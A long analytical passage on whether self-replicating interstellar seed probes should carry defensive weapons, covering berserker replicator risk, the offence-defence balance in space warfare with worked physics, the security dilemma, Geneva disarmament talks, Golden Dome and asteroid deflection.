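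With that range, the griefers would need far fewer machines than Sandberg and Armstrong's figures require. At Hart's density, a sphere 200 light-years in radius holds about 100,000 stars, so an average of 7.4 swarms in range requires only one swarm for every 13,500 stars. But a swarm 200 light-years away would detect a civilization's first radio signals 200 years after they were sent, and its beam would take another 200 years to arrive. In the pre-emption model, nearly every civilization has launched probes by then.

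Swarms that fired at oxygen would avoid that delay, but Earth has had detectable oxygen in its atmosphere for two billion years without harm. The swarms would also be hard to hide, because one for every 13,500 stars comes to more than seven million across the galaxy, and each would have to give off its star's energy as heat. Stross's machines are therefore a poor explanation of the present silence. They remain a serious possibility for the future, because the first griefers could start killing before they had covered the galaxy.

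### What Stone's estimates rest on

Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, used Stross's scenario to argue that spreading to other stars could make civilization less safe. Settlements in many systems protect against local disasters such as asteroid impacts, but do little against a disaster that spreads by itself. Stone listed ten such threats and gave personal best guesses for each, including a 100% chance that self-replicating machines are possible and a 75% chance that they could end a galactic civilization if released.

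The first number is fairly well supported. Living things already copy themselves, so physics clearly allows it, and Ellery considers large self-replicating probes to be within immediate human capacities. But nobody has ever made a machine that can cross between stars and rebuild itself from raw rock, so complete certainty is too strong.

The 75% estimate depends mainly on Stone's belief that attackers will eventually beat defenders. Stone could not imagine a defence against a replicator that studies its opponent's defences and redesigns itself to overcome them. This was a minority view among the people Stone had discussed it with, and Stone is more hopeful about defending settled systems in the 2026 sequel.

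One commenter objected that Stross's scenario involves killing civilizations while they are young, whereas an advanced one could watch for replicators building weapons and destroy them early. This commenter thought it less than 50% likely that attackers would have the advantage in space. Another commenter argued that all technologically mature civilizations would know roughly the same physics, so an outside attacker would have no decisive edge except in territory it already held.

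### Does a small risk become a certainty?

Neither of Stone's guesses gives the probability that somebody will release such machines. For that, Stone relied on small risks adding up over many opportunities, as they do with copying faults. Here each opportunity is one planetary system in one century.

For example, if the risk of a berserker release is one in a trillion per system per century, and there are 100 billion independent systems, the chance of a release somewhere in the galaxy is about 63% after 1,000 years and over 99% after 5,000. Stone thought the most likely motive would be a wish to end suffering across the galaxy, but argued that the motive hardly matters when there are so many chances for a release.

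The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the post, weighed this risk against the safety of having more settlements. In his example, each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying its own civilization and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone's. Survivors can resettle lost planets as long as one planet is left. The risk of total extinction falls as planets are added, reaching a low of roughly seven in a million per century at about six planets. Beyond that, each new planet adds more danger than protection, and with a million planets the risk is about 63% per century.

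Stone's argument reaches near-certainty because it assumes that each system's risk never falls. If settlers in the 100-billion-system example halved that risk every century, the cumulative chance of a release would level off at about 18%. Ord pointed out more generally that indefinite survival requires the risk to keep shrinking by some constant fraction. That is demanding but not obviously impossible for a civilization that can inspect its own systems.

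Another commenter thought Stone treated the chances as too independent. If defences against replicators always work, repeated attempts will never succeed, just as a coin with heads on both sides will never land tails. A long run of heads suggests that a coin is two-headed rather than fair. Stone's own figure of 75% leaves a 25% chance that replicators cannot end a galactic civilization at all, so the overall chance that they do cannot exceed 75%. Stone agreed that a civilization would need the equivalent of a two-headed coin, but asked how it could tell that coin from one that lands tails extremely rarely.

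Several commenters expected AI to prevent the problem. Some suggested sending AI monitors with the settlers to enforce the law. One argued that superintelligence would arrive before an interstellar civilization and would control what every settlement could build. Stone replied that the first mission is the dangerous moment, because it might leave before superintelligence exists and its descendants might later resist being governed. But the forecast Stone cited for the first interstellar mission carrying people had a median date of 2248, so there may be a lot of time to prepare, although uncrewed probes could leave earlier.

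Another objection is that if berserkers are almost certain to appear once enough civilizations can build them, older civilizations should have released some long ago. One commenter noted that planets had billions of years to produce such civilizations before us, and suggested that we may be alone, that the dangers may be exaggerated, or that friendly neighbours may be protecting us. If we are alone, the argument about future settlers still holds, because nobody has existed to release berserkers until now. If we are not alone, Earth's long survival is a reason to lower the estimate, though observer selection limits how far.

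Even if Stone is right about the galaxy, the danger to one seed can be tiny. Suppose a seed operates for 1,000 years and berserkers travel at a tenth of light speed. Berserkers released during that time can reach the seed only if they start within 100 light-years, a region with about 12,500 stars. At one release per trillion systems per century, the chance of a release in that region over the 1,000 years is about one in eight million, compared with 63% for the whole galaxy. This estimate leaves out berserkers that already exist, which are the main danger to a newly landed seed.

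A settlement meant to last millions of years faces a risk much closer to the galaxy-wide one, since berserkers released anywhere could eventually reach it. But it would normally have far more time before they arrived than the 500 years Freitas's seed needs to finish its factory. Stone's argument therefore supports giving such a settlement the ability to build defences later more than it supports arming its seed at launch.

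## How much firepower defence would need

Even if berserkers exist, weapons are worth carrying only if they raise the seed's chance of surviving a meeting with one (*s* in the crude rule). Whether they do depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning the resources an attacker needs to overcome a given amount of resources put into defence. A few lasers and a good telescope may be enough if defence takes few resources, but nothing that fits aboard a probe will help if attack takes far fewer resources than defence.

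Gwern wrote in *Colder Wars* that "there is no percentage in trying to defend" against a moon thrown at close to light speed. Stone leaned the same way in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, pointing out that nuclear weapons could destroy in an hour a country that took thousands of years to build. The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the fullest case for the defender.

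### A war between two galaxies

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge (2025) imagines a war between two civilizations, one filling the Milky Way and the other filling Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Each controls the energy of its whole galaxy and has every technology that known physics allows. He asks which side would need more resources.

The attacker's fastest weapon is the laser. Solar collectors around billions of stars could power beams that together deliver about 10³⁵ watts to a spot a few hundred kilometres across, and the light would arrive without warning. In about two milliseconds, the beams would deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart. (Millidge wrote ten microseconds, a slip that doesn't affect his argument.) But the attacker sees each target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. The attacker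 can therefore hit stars and planets, which move predictably, but not a habitat that keeps changing course at random.

Relativistic projectiles require far more energy but can steer. In the last ten thousand to a hundred thousand years of flight, their sensors can pick out targets and their small engines can adjust course. Near the end, each can split into a swarm. But they travel slower than light, so the defenders have time to respond. The defenders don't have to destroy a projectile, because a small push can make it miss. Space is so empty that it will then probably hit nothing else.

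Invading replicators are the weakest weapon at the start of a war because they have to brake before they land. They must carry fuel for this and fire their exhaust towards the defenders, perhaps for thousands of years, which makes surprise difficult. When they land, the defenders' factories are already running. Millidge expected attackers to send replicators only after a long bombardment, to settle in the wreckage, multiply, and build lasers close to the surviving targets.

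His defender spreads out among billions of mobile habitats, so that attacking it is "like trying to punch holes in a fog". It keeps spare factories cold and switched off on obscure orbits. It has sensors far beyond the galaxy's edge, clouds of dust across the likely approaches, and lasers to push projectiles aside. It keeps the ability to strike back after an attack, and hunts down any replicator that gets through before it can gather resources.

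A defender like this is heavily armed, because removing every intruder from a galaxy requires weapons that can reach all of it. Millidge's result therefore gives little support for a seed whose interceptors cannot go beyond its own moon.

In 2026 Rob Wiblin, of the podcast *80,000 Hours*, presented the analysis to a wider audience. He concluded that whoever fills a galaxy first will probably keep it, because conquest would use more resources than it gained. He repeated most of Millidge's figures, so his version is not an independent check. Commenters replied that attackers might hide their ships, find a way to brake without a bright exhaust, or have far more industry than the defender. Nobody can test the first two objections, because they depend on technology that doesn't exist. The third needs no new technology, and it matters a great deal for a young seed.

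### How big the laser has to be

Even a perfect laser beam spreads as it travels. If λ is the wavelength, *L* the distance and *D* the width of the mirror that sends the beam, the radius of the spot is

*r* = 1.22 λ*L* / *D*

For infrared light with a wavelength of a millionth of a metre, a distance of 2.4 × 10²² metres to Andromeda and a spot 300 km in radius, the mirror must measure

*D* = 1.22 × 10⁻⁶ × 2.4 × 10²² / (3 × 10⁵) ≈ 10¹¹ metres

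Focusing the beam to a 300 km spot would take an aperture 100 million kilometres wide, or two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Millidge wrote of apertures "thousands of kilometers across", which are at least 10,000 times too small. He himself estimated that a telescope array would have to be about 100 AU across to see details 1 km wide in Andromeda, and the same optics apply to a beam. An anonymous online critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, also raises diffraction, but its figure of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres is at least 1,000 times too large.

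A telescope can consist of small mirrors with wide gaps between them, but gaps ruin a laser weapon. If the mirrors fill only 1% of the array's area, at most 1% of the power lands in the central spot.

Planets could be vulnerable even with the correction. A beam from a 5,000 km mirror in Andromeda would spread to a radius of about six million kilometres by the time it reached the Earth. If the attackers could still send 10³⁵ watts, the Earth would absorb enough energy to break apart in about half an hour.

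The beam's spread hardly matters between neighbouring stars. From ten light-years away, a mirror about 400 km wide produces the same 300 km spot. Heating that spot with a million watts per square metre, enough to melt steel, would take less than a billionth of the Sun's output. A berserker with a few centuries of industry behind it might manage that, and its beam would burn whatever a seed had left on the surface of its moon. Gwern noted that defenders on a solid body can dig in hundreds of metres deep and use their surroundings to absorb heat, so tunnels would save some of the equipment, but the telescopes and radio dishes would be lost.

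### What distance does for the defender

In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Anders Sandberg said that distance itself protects a target that can move. He had calculated that lasers powered by a whole star could boil planets many light-years away. The same lasers would be nearly useless against a spacecraft moving at random, because the gunners would see only where it had been years earlier. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) likewise says that fast ships can reduce threats by following an unpredictable path.

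Distance also gives warning of projectiles. If a defender first sees a projectile at a distance *d*, and the projectile moves at a fraction β of the speed of light *c*, the time left before impact is

warning = (*d*/*c*) × (1/β − 1)

The subtraction is needed because the projectile keeps approaching while its light travels to the defender. At 0.9c, a projectile one light-hour away takes 4,000 seconds to arrive, but its light takes 3,600, which leaves the defender 400 seconds to respond. The anonymous critique omits the subtraction and gives the defender the full 4,000.

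| Where the attack starts, or is first seen | Age of a laser's aim when the beam arrives | How far a target has strayed at 1 metre per second | Warning of a projectile at 0.9c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andromeda | 5 million years | 160 billion km | 278,000 years |
| A star ten light-years away | 20 years | 630,000 km | 1.1 years |
| One light-hour away | 2 hours | 7 km | 400 seconds |

Straying by 630,000 km takes a habitat well clear of a 300 km laser spot, but straying by 7 km does not. Faster projectiles shorten the warning further. At 0.99c, it falls to about 37 days for a launch from ten light-years away and 36 seconds for a launch from one light-hour away.

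Millidge recognized that his conclusion depends on distance. Between neighbouring stars, he thought the two sides would be "much more finely balanced", with the defender having only a small advantage, but he offered no calculation for that case. Sandberg also expected the balance to change with scale. Fighting in Earth orbit would be very dangerous because everything is close together, while the expansion of the universe permanently separates the most distant parties. Korhonen accepted that victims in a crowded galaxy might have no time to develop effective defences, though more witnesses would be nearby.

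A seed that has to mine cannot move freely. In Freitas's design, it spends 500 years building on one moon, whose orbit any attacker can predict. A seed could instead choose a smaller body that it can move. Changing the speed of an asteroid 1 km across by one metre per second would take about 44,000 tonnes of propellant with an exhaust speed of 30 km/s. A one-gigawatt power plant, with about the output of a large nuclear reactor, could supply the energy in seven or eight months. The change in speed might make a laser fired from another star miss, but a projectile with sensors could follow the asteroid. Sandberg said that he had not yet worked out what "the ultimate missile" would be.

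### Seeing a projectile in time

The seed gets 1.1 years of warning from ten light-years away only if it sees the launch. Otherwise, it has to spot a small dark object in flight. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, proposed looking for cosmic microwave background radiation that has changed frequency by bouncing off a fast ship. *Scouting the spectrum for interstellar travellers* (2012) proposes looking for reflected starlight, and notes that relativistic effects make an approaching ship easier to see.

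Neither method would help much against a rock. A million-tonne rock about 85 metres across, moving at 0.9c, would scatter less than a watt of the microwave background. Inside a galaxy, however, it would also run into gas. At one atom per cubic centimetre, the collisions would heat it with about 700 megawatts and keep it at nearly 600°C. Coating an asteroid in soot, as Gwern suggested attackers could do, would not hide this heat. By a rough estimate, a large survey telescope of today's kind could see the glow from about a light-day away if it was pointing the right way, which would give the seed 2.7 hours before impact.

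Small projectiles are much harder to see. A 1 kg pellet has a millionth of the rock's surface area, so the same telescope would see it from only a thousandth of the distance, leaving less than ten seconds before impact. At 0.9c, that pellet carries as much energy as 28 megatons of TNT.

Interstellar dust limits the attacker too. Sandberg expected each grain to explode against a fast probe like a small nuclear weapon, so an attacker must add shielding, slow down or send spares. He also warned that astronomers don't know how much gravel lies between the stars, because most grains larger than fine dust can't be seen from afar.

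### Pushing a million-tonne rock aside

Deflection is the strongest part of Millidge's case, and a worked example shows how large the advantage can be. At 0.9c, the kinetic energy of the million-tonne (10⁹ kg) rock is

(γ − 1)*mc*² = 1.29 × 10⁹ × 9 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ joules

where γ = 1/√(1 − β²), or 2.29 at this speed. Suppose the rock is heading for the centre of a moon 200 km across, and the defenders push it 400 seconds before impact. To miss, it has to move 100 km sideways, which takes a sideways speed *v* of 250 metres per second. Light with energy *E* carries momentum *E*/*c*, so a beam that the rock absorbs must deliver

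*E* = γ*mvc* = 2.29 × 10⁹ × 250 × 3 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁰ joules

The attacker therefore spends about 700,000 times as much energy as the defender. Boiling material off the rock's side could improve the ratio, because escaping vapour gives much more thrust per joule than light does.

But 1.7 × 10²⁰ joules is still about three months of humanity's present energy use, and that figure assumes the whole push comes at the start. A steady push over the full 400 seconds needs twice the energy, delivered at roughly five times the rate at which the Earth receives energy from sunlight.

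The push also has to come from the side. A laser on the moon would hit the rock head-on and mostly just slow it by a trivial amount. It would also fire late. When the moon's telescopes see the rock one light-hour away, it is already only six light-minutes away, and a beam fired at once reaches it 210 seconds before impact. The defenders need stations far out from the moon, each with its own sensors and permission to fire without asking. Since an attack can come from any direction, the stations have to surround the moon. Covering a sphere one light-hour in radius with one station per square AU would take about 650 stations.

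Dust takes fewer resources if the defenders know where to put it. When the rock hits one gram of dust, the collision releases as much energy as 28 kilotons of TNT. About five tonnes of dust, spread over a disc 200 km wide, would ensure that the rock hit a gram wherever it crossed the disc. Covering every direction at a distance of one light-hour would take 2.5 × 10¹⁸ kg of dust, the mass of an asteroid more than 100 km across.

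Breaking up the rock may not save the target. Gwern objected that the fragments of a shattered projectile keep flying in the same direction, and he is right at short range. If the gram of dust scattered the whole rock as efficiently as possible, the fragments would spread about 80 km to each side in 400 seconds. Around 35 tonnes of them would still hit a base 1 km across, with about a million megatons of energy.

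An attacker could also break up the rock deliberately. If a million one-tonne pieces arrived together, the defenders would have to deal with 2,500 a second. Millidge thought a defence powered by an entire star could handle "hundreds or thousands" a second. A projectile that can steer will correct for an early push, so the defenders have to blind it or make it use up its fuel first. Gwern added that a large projectile could carry lasers to fight back, and it would only have to hold out until impact.

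### When the seed is the newcomer

This assumes that the defender has as much industry as the attacker. Millidge warned that a strong civilization could destroy a young one using few resources, and the anonymous critic objects that his result follows from his assumption that the two sides are equal. A seed and a berserker will rarely be equal when they meet, and much depends on which arrived first.

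If the berserker is already established, the seed is in the same position as Millidge's invaders. It brakes for four years with its engine lit, carries delicate machinery, and has no factory. The berserker has had time to prepare and can put gravel in its path. At 12% of light speed, the cruising speed of Freitas's ship, each gram hits with the energy of about 156 tonnes of TNT. Carrying weapons would also make the ship much heavier. If the whole ship grew in proportion to its 443-tonne SEED package, each tonne of weapons in the package would add more than 20,000 tonnes at launch.

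A seed's makers would do better to avoid such a system. Millidge noted that working industry has to give off heat, so the makers could survey each destination with telescopes before launch and skip any that looked too warm. But a survey would miss a berserker that had switched itself off to wait, as Millidge recommended for a defender's spare factories.

If the seed has been established for centuries, it has the defender's advantages, because the berserker arrives as a single fragile ship with a bright exhaust. The seed must still be able to intercept the ship before it lands among the comets.

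The hardest case is a seed that has landed but not finished building. Suppose its power plant produces one gigawatt. It would need about 5,400 years to store the 1.7 × 10²⁰ joules required to deflect the million-tonne rock, but less than three minutes to store enough to deflect a 1 kg pellet with 400 seconds' notice. With only ten seconds' notice, deflecting the pellet takes about 40 times as much energy, or two hours' output, and the laser has to deliver it almost instantly. A young seed could perhaps protect itself against a few pellets if it detected them in time, but not against an enemy that could launch million-tonne rocks.

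Even if the 700,000-to-one ratio held for every kind of attack, a berserker that kept doubling would eventually overcome it. A seed that started with the same strength as the berserker and did not grow would be safe for about 19,000 years if the berserker doubled every 1,000 years, but for only about 194 years if it doubled every ten. By comparison, Freitas's factory takes 500 years to build.

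## Whether defensive weapons can be told from offensive ones

A laser that could push a million-tonne rock off course would help protect a seed, but a rival might worry that the seed could also aim it at other targets. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explained that many of the things a state does for its own safety make other states less safe.

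Householders can bar their windows without alarming the neighbours, but countries often can't protect themselves without threatening others. Before the First World War, Britain wanted a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany began building its own, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a stronger German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring anyone closer to Berlin. He overlooked that the British fleet could already cut Germany off from its trade and colonies.

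The dilemma is worst for states that are easy to destroy. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its neighbours do, but a vulnerable one has to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. Jervis contrasted Britain after the Napoleonic Wars, which could ignore minor disturbances abroad, with Austria, which had strong neighbours and claimed a right to interfere in other states' affairs. A seed that spends 500 years building on one moon is vulnerable in the way Austria was.

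### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis thought the severity of the dilemma depended mainly on two variables. One is the offence-defence balance, which he divided into two parts. The first, the relative cost of attack and defence, determines whether states can avoid an arms race. The second, whether states with their existing forces do better to strike first or wait, determines how dangerous a crisis becomes.

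The other variable is distinguishability, or how far an observer can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. If the difference is clear, peaceful states can recognize one another, and they can all agree to ban the offensive kind. They also get a warning before a war, because an aggressor has to build offensive weapons first. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds:

| Which side has the advantage | Can observers tell the weapons apart? | What a peaceful state can do |
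|---|---|---|
| Attack | No | Very little. It has to arm like an aggressor and is tempted to strike first. |
| Defence | No | Keep its forces small, react slowly, and judge others by how much they arm |
| Attack | Yes | Buy defensive arms if it can afford enough of them, and watch for offensive ones elsewhere |
| Defence | Yes | Rely on defensive arms alone |

Jervis thought most of history resembled the second row. Europe before 1914 looked more like the first, but largely because its leaders misjudged the technology. They expected whoever attacked first to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. A rival's mistaken belief about whether attack or defense has the advantage in space could be just as dangerous.

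Two mature civilizations in different galaxies probably belong in one of the rows where defence has the advantage. A young seed near a stronger neighbour belongs in one of the other rows. If observers can tell its defensive weapons from offensive ones, the seed can protect itself without frightening anyone, although complete protection may take more resources than it has.

Even if defensive weapons can be told from offensive ones, a peaceful state may want offensive weapons. Jervis gave three reasons: defensive weapons may cost too much, the state may need to recover lost territory, or it may have to attack to end a war or help a third party. A seed facing a berserker that multiplies among the comets might have all three. A rival could then correctly identify the seed's weapons as offensive but be wrong about its intentions.

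### The attempt to sort weapons at Geneva

Governments tried to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones at the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932. President Franklin Roosevelt told the delegates in 1933 that if every nation gave up the weapons that made a successful attack possible, their defences would become impregnable.

Delegates to the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932–34 spent much of their time arguing about which weapons were offensive. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said it depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. The French foreign minister thought the only way to tell was to ask what the weapon's owner intended, which made classifying weapons pointless, since the classification was supposed to reveal intentions. Germany even called France's border forts offensive, because they could shelter an army that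 was about to attack. Hitler's Germany walked out in October 1933, and the conference broke down the next year without banning anything.

Germany's complaint about forts had some merit. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once Germany fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could not enter Germany, and would change their foreign policies. In 1973, Egypt could attack Israel only because anti-aircraft missiles covered the battlefield. A seed with only a perfect shield would be harmless, but the same shield would protect a seed preparing to attack.

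Jervis accepted that no simple definition would work, but thought the critics had gone too far. He quoted the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, who replied that there could still be clear cases on either side of a blurred boundary. Most delegations agreed that heavy tanks and large mobile guns were especially useful to an attacker. A committee of military experts agreed that weapons that could not move by themselves, or could move only after a long delay, were purely defensive.

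Jervis also asked which side would still want a weapon if the other side had none. France would not have needed tanks if Germany had none, but Germany needed them to break through the French lines even if France had none. By that test, relativistic projectiles are offensive, because an attacker wants them even against an unarmed target. A debris screen is defensive, because nobody needs one unless someone else has projectiles. A laser also counts as defensive if a seed wants it only to deflect projectiles, but a rival can't see why the seed wants it.

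### Missile defence and Golden Dome

Nuclear weapons reversed some of the usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive". Once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other's cities, each relied on the threat of retaliation to prevent an attack. Jervis pointed out that anti-missile defences for cities then counted as offensive, because their owner could strike without fearing retaliation. Warning systems and stronger missile silos still counted as defensive, since neither made it easier to strike first. Some arms controllers therefore opposed anti-missile defences for cities but favoured them for missile fields.

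The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 followed this logic, limiting each country to two defended sites and later to one, with no more than 100 interceptors. The United States announced its withdrawal in December 2001. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new Russian weapons designed to get past missile defences and described them as a response to that withdrawal.

The dispute revived in January 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered work on the system now called Golden Dome. It is meant to protect the United States from every kind of missile, including Russian and Chinese missiles, with interceptors on land, at sea and in orbit. The order also calls for ways to destroy missiles before launch.

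In *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, Lamb and Grego (2026) see no prospect of an effective defence against long-range missiles in the foreseeable future. They expect rivals to react anyway, because rivals plan for what a defence might become as well as what it can do now. A programme costing hundreds of billions of dollars gives rivals reason to add warheads, develop missiles that evade interceptors, and prepare to attack satellites. Russia can add warheads quickly, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Lamb and Grego worry most about interceptors that hit missiles just after launch, because these would leave so little time for decisions that crises would become more automated and more prone to mistakes.

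Russia and China jointly called the US Golden Dome project destabilizing in May 2025. Sputnik Brasil's *Cúpula Dourada dos EUA ameaça a estabilidade global* (2026), from a Russian state news outlet, repeats Moscow's warning that the project could start a catastrophic arms race in space. Some American analysts share the concern. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) argues that the system could cause an arms race without providing the protection it promises.

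It is hard to know how much missile defence has changed what Russia and China build. China's nuclear expansion began before Trump's order, and Russia has an interest in blaming Washington for weapons it may have wanted anyway. But the reaction to Golden Dome shows that a missile defence system can alarm rivals long before it works.

The argument applies to a seed only if a rival relies on the threat of retaliation to restrain the seed. A shield would threaten nobody if the seed could never attack, but a shielded seed could later build offensive weapons in safety, and the rival could then no longer punish an attack. Limiting the number of interceptors, as the ABM Treaty did, might help. For example, 100 interceptors could protect a seed from a lone berserker, while a rival able to launch 1,000 projectiles could still retaliate. But a berserker that had multiplied could also get through, so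 reassuring the rival would leave the seed less protected.

### Asteroids as weapons

Plans to protect the Earth from asteroids raised a similar problem, known as the deflection dilemma. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, argued that anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can also deflect a harmless one toward it. They thought this would be harder, but not by orders of magnitude. They calculated that nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could steer the asteroid 1991 OA into the Earth in 2070.

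Such opportunities looked rare, because only about one of the 100 or so large asteroids then known would pass close enough in a century. But astronomers expected to find about 2,000, and with a full catalogue, an attacker might need only a few years to choose an asteroid and steer it into the Earth. Sagan and Ostro put the chance of a civilization-wrecking natural impact at one in a few thousand per century, and thought misuse was probably more likely. They recommended developing the technology only after astronomers found a threatening asteroid, when there would probably still be decades to prepare.

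*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, published in 2024 by the nonprofit Founders Pledge, replies that asteroids make poor weapons. ("SSSB" stands for small solar system body.) Almost any push will make an incoming asteroid miss, but an attacker has to steer one into a small target. Defenders can also push away an asteroid sent by an attacker. The analysis quotes a RAND study which found that asteroids as destructive as nuclear weapons could be found after perhaps a month or two. But they would take months to arrive, so countries that already have nuclear weapons would gain little from them.

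The Founders Pledge argument is mostly qualitative, and calculations by others give some support to both sides. *Impact Deflection of Potentially Hazardous Asteroids Using Current Launch Vehicles* (Koenig and Chyba, 2007) modelled 795 potentially hazardous asteroids. With 20 years' notice, changing an asteroid's speed by less than 5 millimetres per second would protect the Earth from nearly all of them. *On the sensitivity of Apophis' 2029 Earth approach to small asteroid impacts* (2024) considers Apophis, an asteroid about 325 metres across that will pass close to the Earth in 2029. A change of about 100 millimetres per second, in a fairly wide range of directions and timings, could make it hit the Earth.

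This suggests that a crude attack needs a push about 20 times as large as a defence does, although the two calculations assume different amounts of notice. A precise attacker could use a much smaller push, because a change of 0.3 millimetres per second could send Apophis through a "keyhole", a small region of space that would lead it to hit the Earth on a later pass. This would require careful aim, since the nearest important keyholes are about 200 km from its expected path.

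Defenders can also choose tools that make poor weapons. Koenig and Chyba found that a simple block of metal, launched on an existing type of rocket, could deflect a 250-metre asteroid without nuclear warheads, given five years' notice. Lubin, Hughes and colleagues (2016), in *Directed Energy Missions for Planetary Defense*, proposed a small spacecraft that would fly to an asteroid and slowly boil material off its surface with a laser. Deflecting an asteroid the size of Apophis would take one to 15 years.

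These tools can be weak because a tiny push years in advance grows into a wide miss. But a seed may have only 400 seconds to deflect a relativistic projectile, so it needs enormous power. The Founders Pledge analysis notes that a civilization with that much power would prefer beam weapons to asteroids, because beams strike faster, can be reused, and have plausible civilian uses.

### Turning a defensive laser on a neighbour

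A rough calculation shows what a rival would have to fear. Suppose the seed wants a laser that can focus on a projectile 20 metres across from one light-hour away. The spot must then have a radius *r* of 10 metres. For infrared light with a wavelength λ of a millionth of a metre, over a distance *L* of 1.08 × 10¹² metres, the mirror needs a width of

*D* = 1.22 λ*L* / *r* = 1.22 × 10⁻⁶ × 1.08 × 10¹² / 10 ≈ 130,000 metres

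or 130 km. The spot grows in proportion to distance, and four light-years is about 35,000 light-hours. If the seed turns the mirror towards a planet four light-years away, the beam therefore lights a circle about 350 km in radius, roughly the area of Japan.

Pushing the million-tonne rock aside over 400 seconds takes about 8.6 × 10¹⁷ watts. Spread over that circle, the same power delivers

8.6 × 10¹⁷ / (π × (3.5 × 10⁵)²) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁶ watts per square metre

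which is about 1,600 times as strong as sunlight on Earth and more than enough to melt steel. A planet's orbit is easy to predict, so the delay in aiming hardly matters.

A less capable laser would do less damage but would still be a weapon:

| What the laser can deflect | Mirror width | Power | Effect on a planet four light-years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 13,000-tonne rock, 20 metres across | 130 km | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ watts | 21 times sunlight, over a circle 350 km in radius |
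| A million-tonne rock, 85 metres across | 31 km | 8.6 × 10¹⁷ watts | 90 times sunlight, over a circle 1,500 km in radius |
| Either one | 130 km | 8.6 × 10¹⁷ watts | 1,600 times sunlight, over a circle 350 km in radius |

Even the first of these could start fires across a region the size of Japan. These figures are based on perfect mirrors and include only the energy needed to push the rock, so a real system would probably be larger.

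Millidge noted that a giant laser is not a clear sign of hostile intent, because its equipment differs little from what a civilization would build to transmit power in peacetime. A seed might also want such a laser to push its copies towards other stars.

Whether the seed could use the laser to start a war and win it depends on where the rival keeps its weapons. Jervis classed submarine-launched missiles as defensive because they could retaliate against cities but were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and could not find the other side's submarines. By that reasoning, against a rival whose weapons keep moving, the laser is good only for retaliation, because the seed's information about where to aim would be eight years out of date when the beam arrived. If all the rival's weapons are on one planet, the laser could destroy them in a surprise attack.

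A dust screen would be much easier to recognize as defensive, because it cannot reach another star. But a young seed could not gather nearly enough dust to cover every direction, so it could not build the defence that would seem least threatening to a rival.

### Breakout time

The seed could reassure its neighbours by not building the laser at all. How much that helps depends on breakout time, which is how long an unarmed industry would need to build a usable arsenal. Jervis thought aggressors would give warning because building offensive weapons almost always takes a fair amount of time and is hard to disguise. A self-replicating industry might need very little time. If it doubles every *T* years and has to grow by a factor *G*, its breakout time is

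*T* × log₂*G*

An industry that started at a million tonnes and doubled every month would grow 10¹⁴-fold in just under four years, reaching about a third of the mass of Mercury. The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light-years away, so observers there would still see the original million-tonne industry when the build-up was complete.

The difficulty of shedding waste heat might make monthly doublings impossible, but a seed wouldn't need 10¹⁴-fold growth to arm itself. Going from a one-gigawatt power plant to the 8.6 × 10¹⁷ watts of the large laser takes about 30 doublings. A rival can interrupt this only if its attack arrives before the last doubling. At a distance of *d* light-years, the rival waits *d* years to see the build-up begin, and its laser beam takes another *d* years to arrive. Ships at a tenth of light speed would take 10*d* years instead.

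| Doubling time | Breakout time | Farthest rival that could interrupt with a laser | Farthest rival that could interrupt with ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.5 years | 1.2 light-years | 0.2 light-years |
| One year | 30 years | 15 light-years | 2.7 light-years |
| Ten years | 300 years | 150 light-years | 27 light-years |
| 1,000 years | 30,000 years | 15,000 light-years | 2,700 light-years |

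A rival at almost any neighbouring star could interfere if the seed's industry grew at the pace of Freitas's starship, but none would be close enough if the industry doubled every month. A limit on how fast the industry can grow might therefore reassure a rival more than the absence of weapons.

Rivals get some warning even in the worst case. The seed cannot fire until it finishes the build-up, and its beam travels at the same speed as the light that shows the build-up beginning. A rival at any distance therefore sees the first signs one breakout time before the beam can arrive. In the monthly case, the rival would have 2.5 years to evacuate its planets or build its own defences, though it couldn't stop the seed from arming.

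This warning is useful only if the rival understands what it sees. A peaceful settlement might grow to the same size to house people or run computers. It would then have the power supply and need only the mirror, so its breakout time could be very short even if it had taken thousands of years to grow. As with Golden Dome, a rival would have reason to prepare for what the seed could do next as well as what it can do now.

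### What a rival could still look for

The experts at Geneva treated mobility as the best sign of an offensive weapon, but this test works badly in space. A laser fixed to a moon can reach another star, and a habitat may need to keep moving to avoid being hit. Mobility is still a useful test for ships and for interceptors with limited fuel.

For lasers, range is a better guide, and it depends on both the mirror and the power supply. A mirror 1 km wide can focus its beam to a spot 10 metres in radius only out to 27 light-seconds. Four light-years away, the beam would cover a circle 46,000 km in radius. At 8.6 × 10¹⁷ watts, it would still add 9% to the sunlight falling on the whole of a planet like Earth, so a small mirror alone does not make a laser harmless at that distance. At ten trillion watts, about half of what humanity uses, the beam would add only about a millionth. A laser with that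 mirror and power would pose no danger to planets around other stars, but it could easily destroy a visiting ship.

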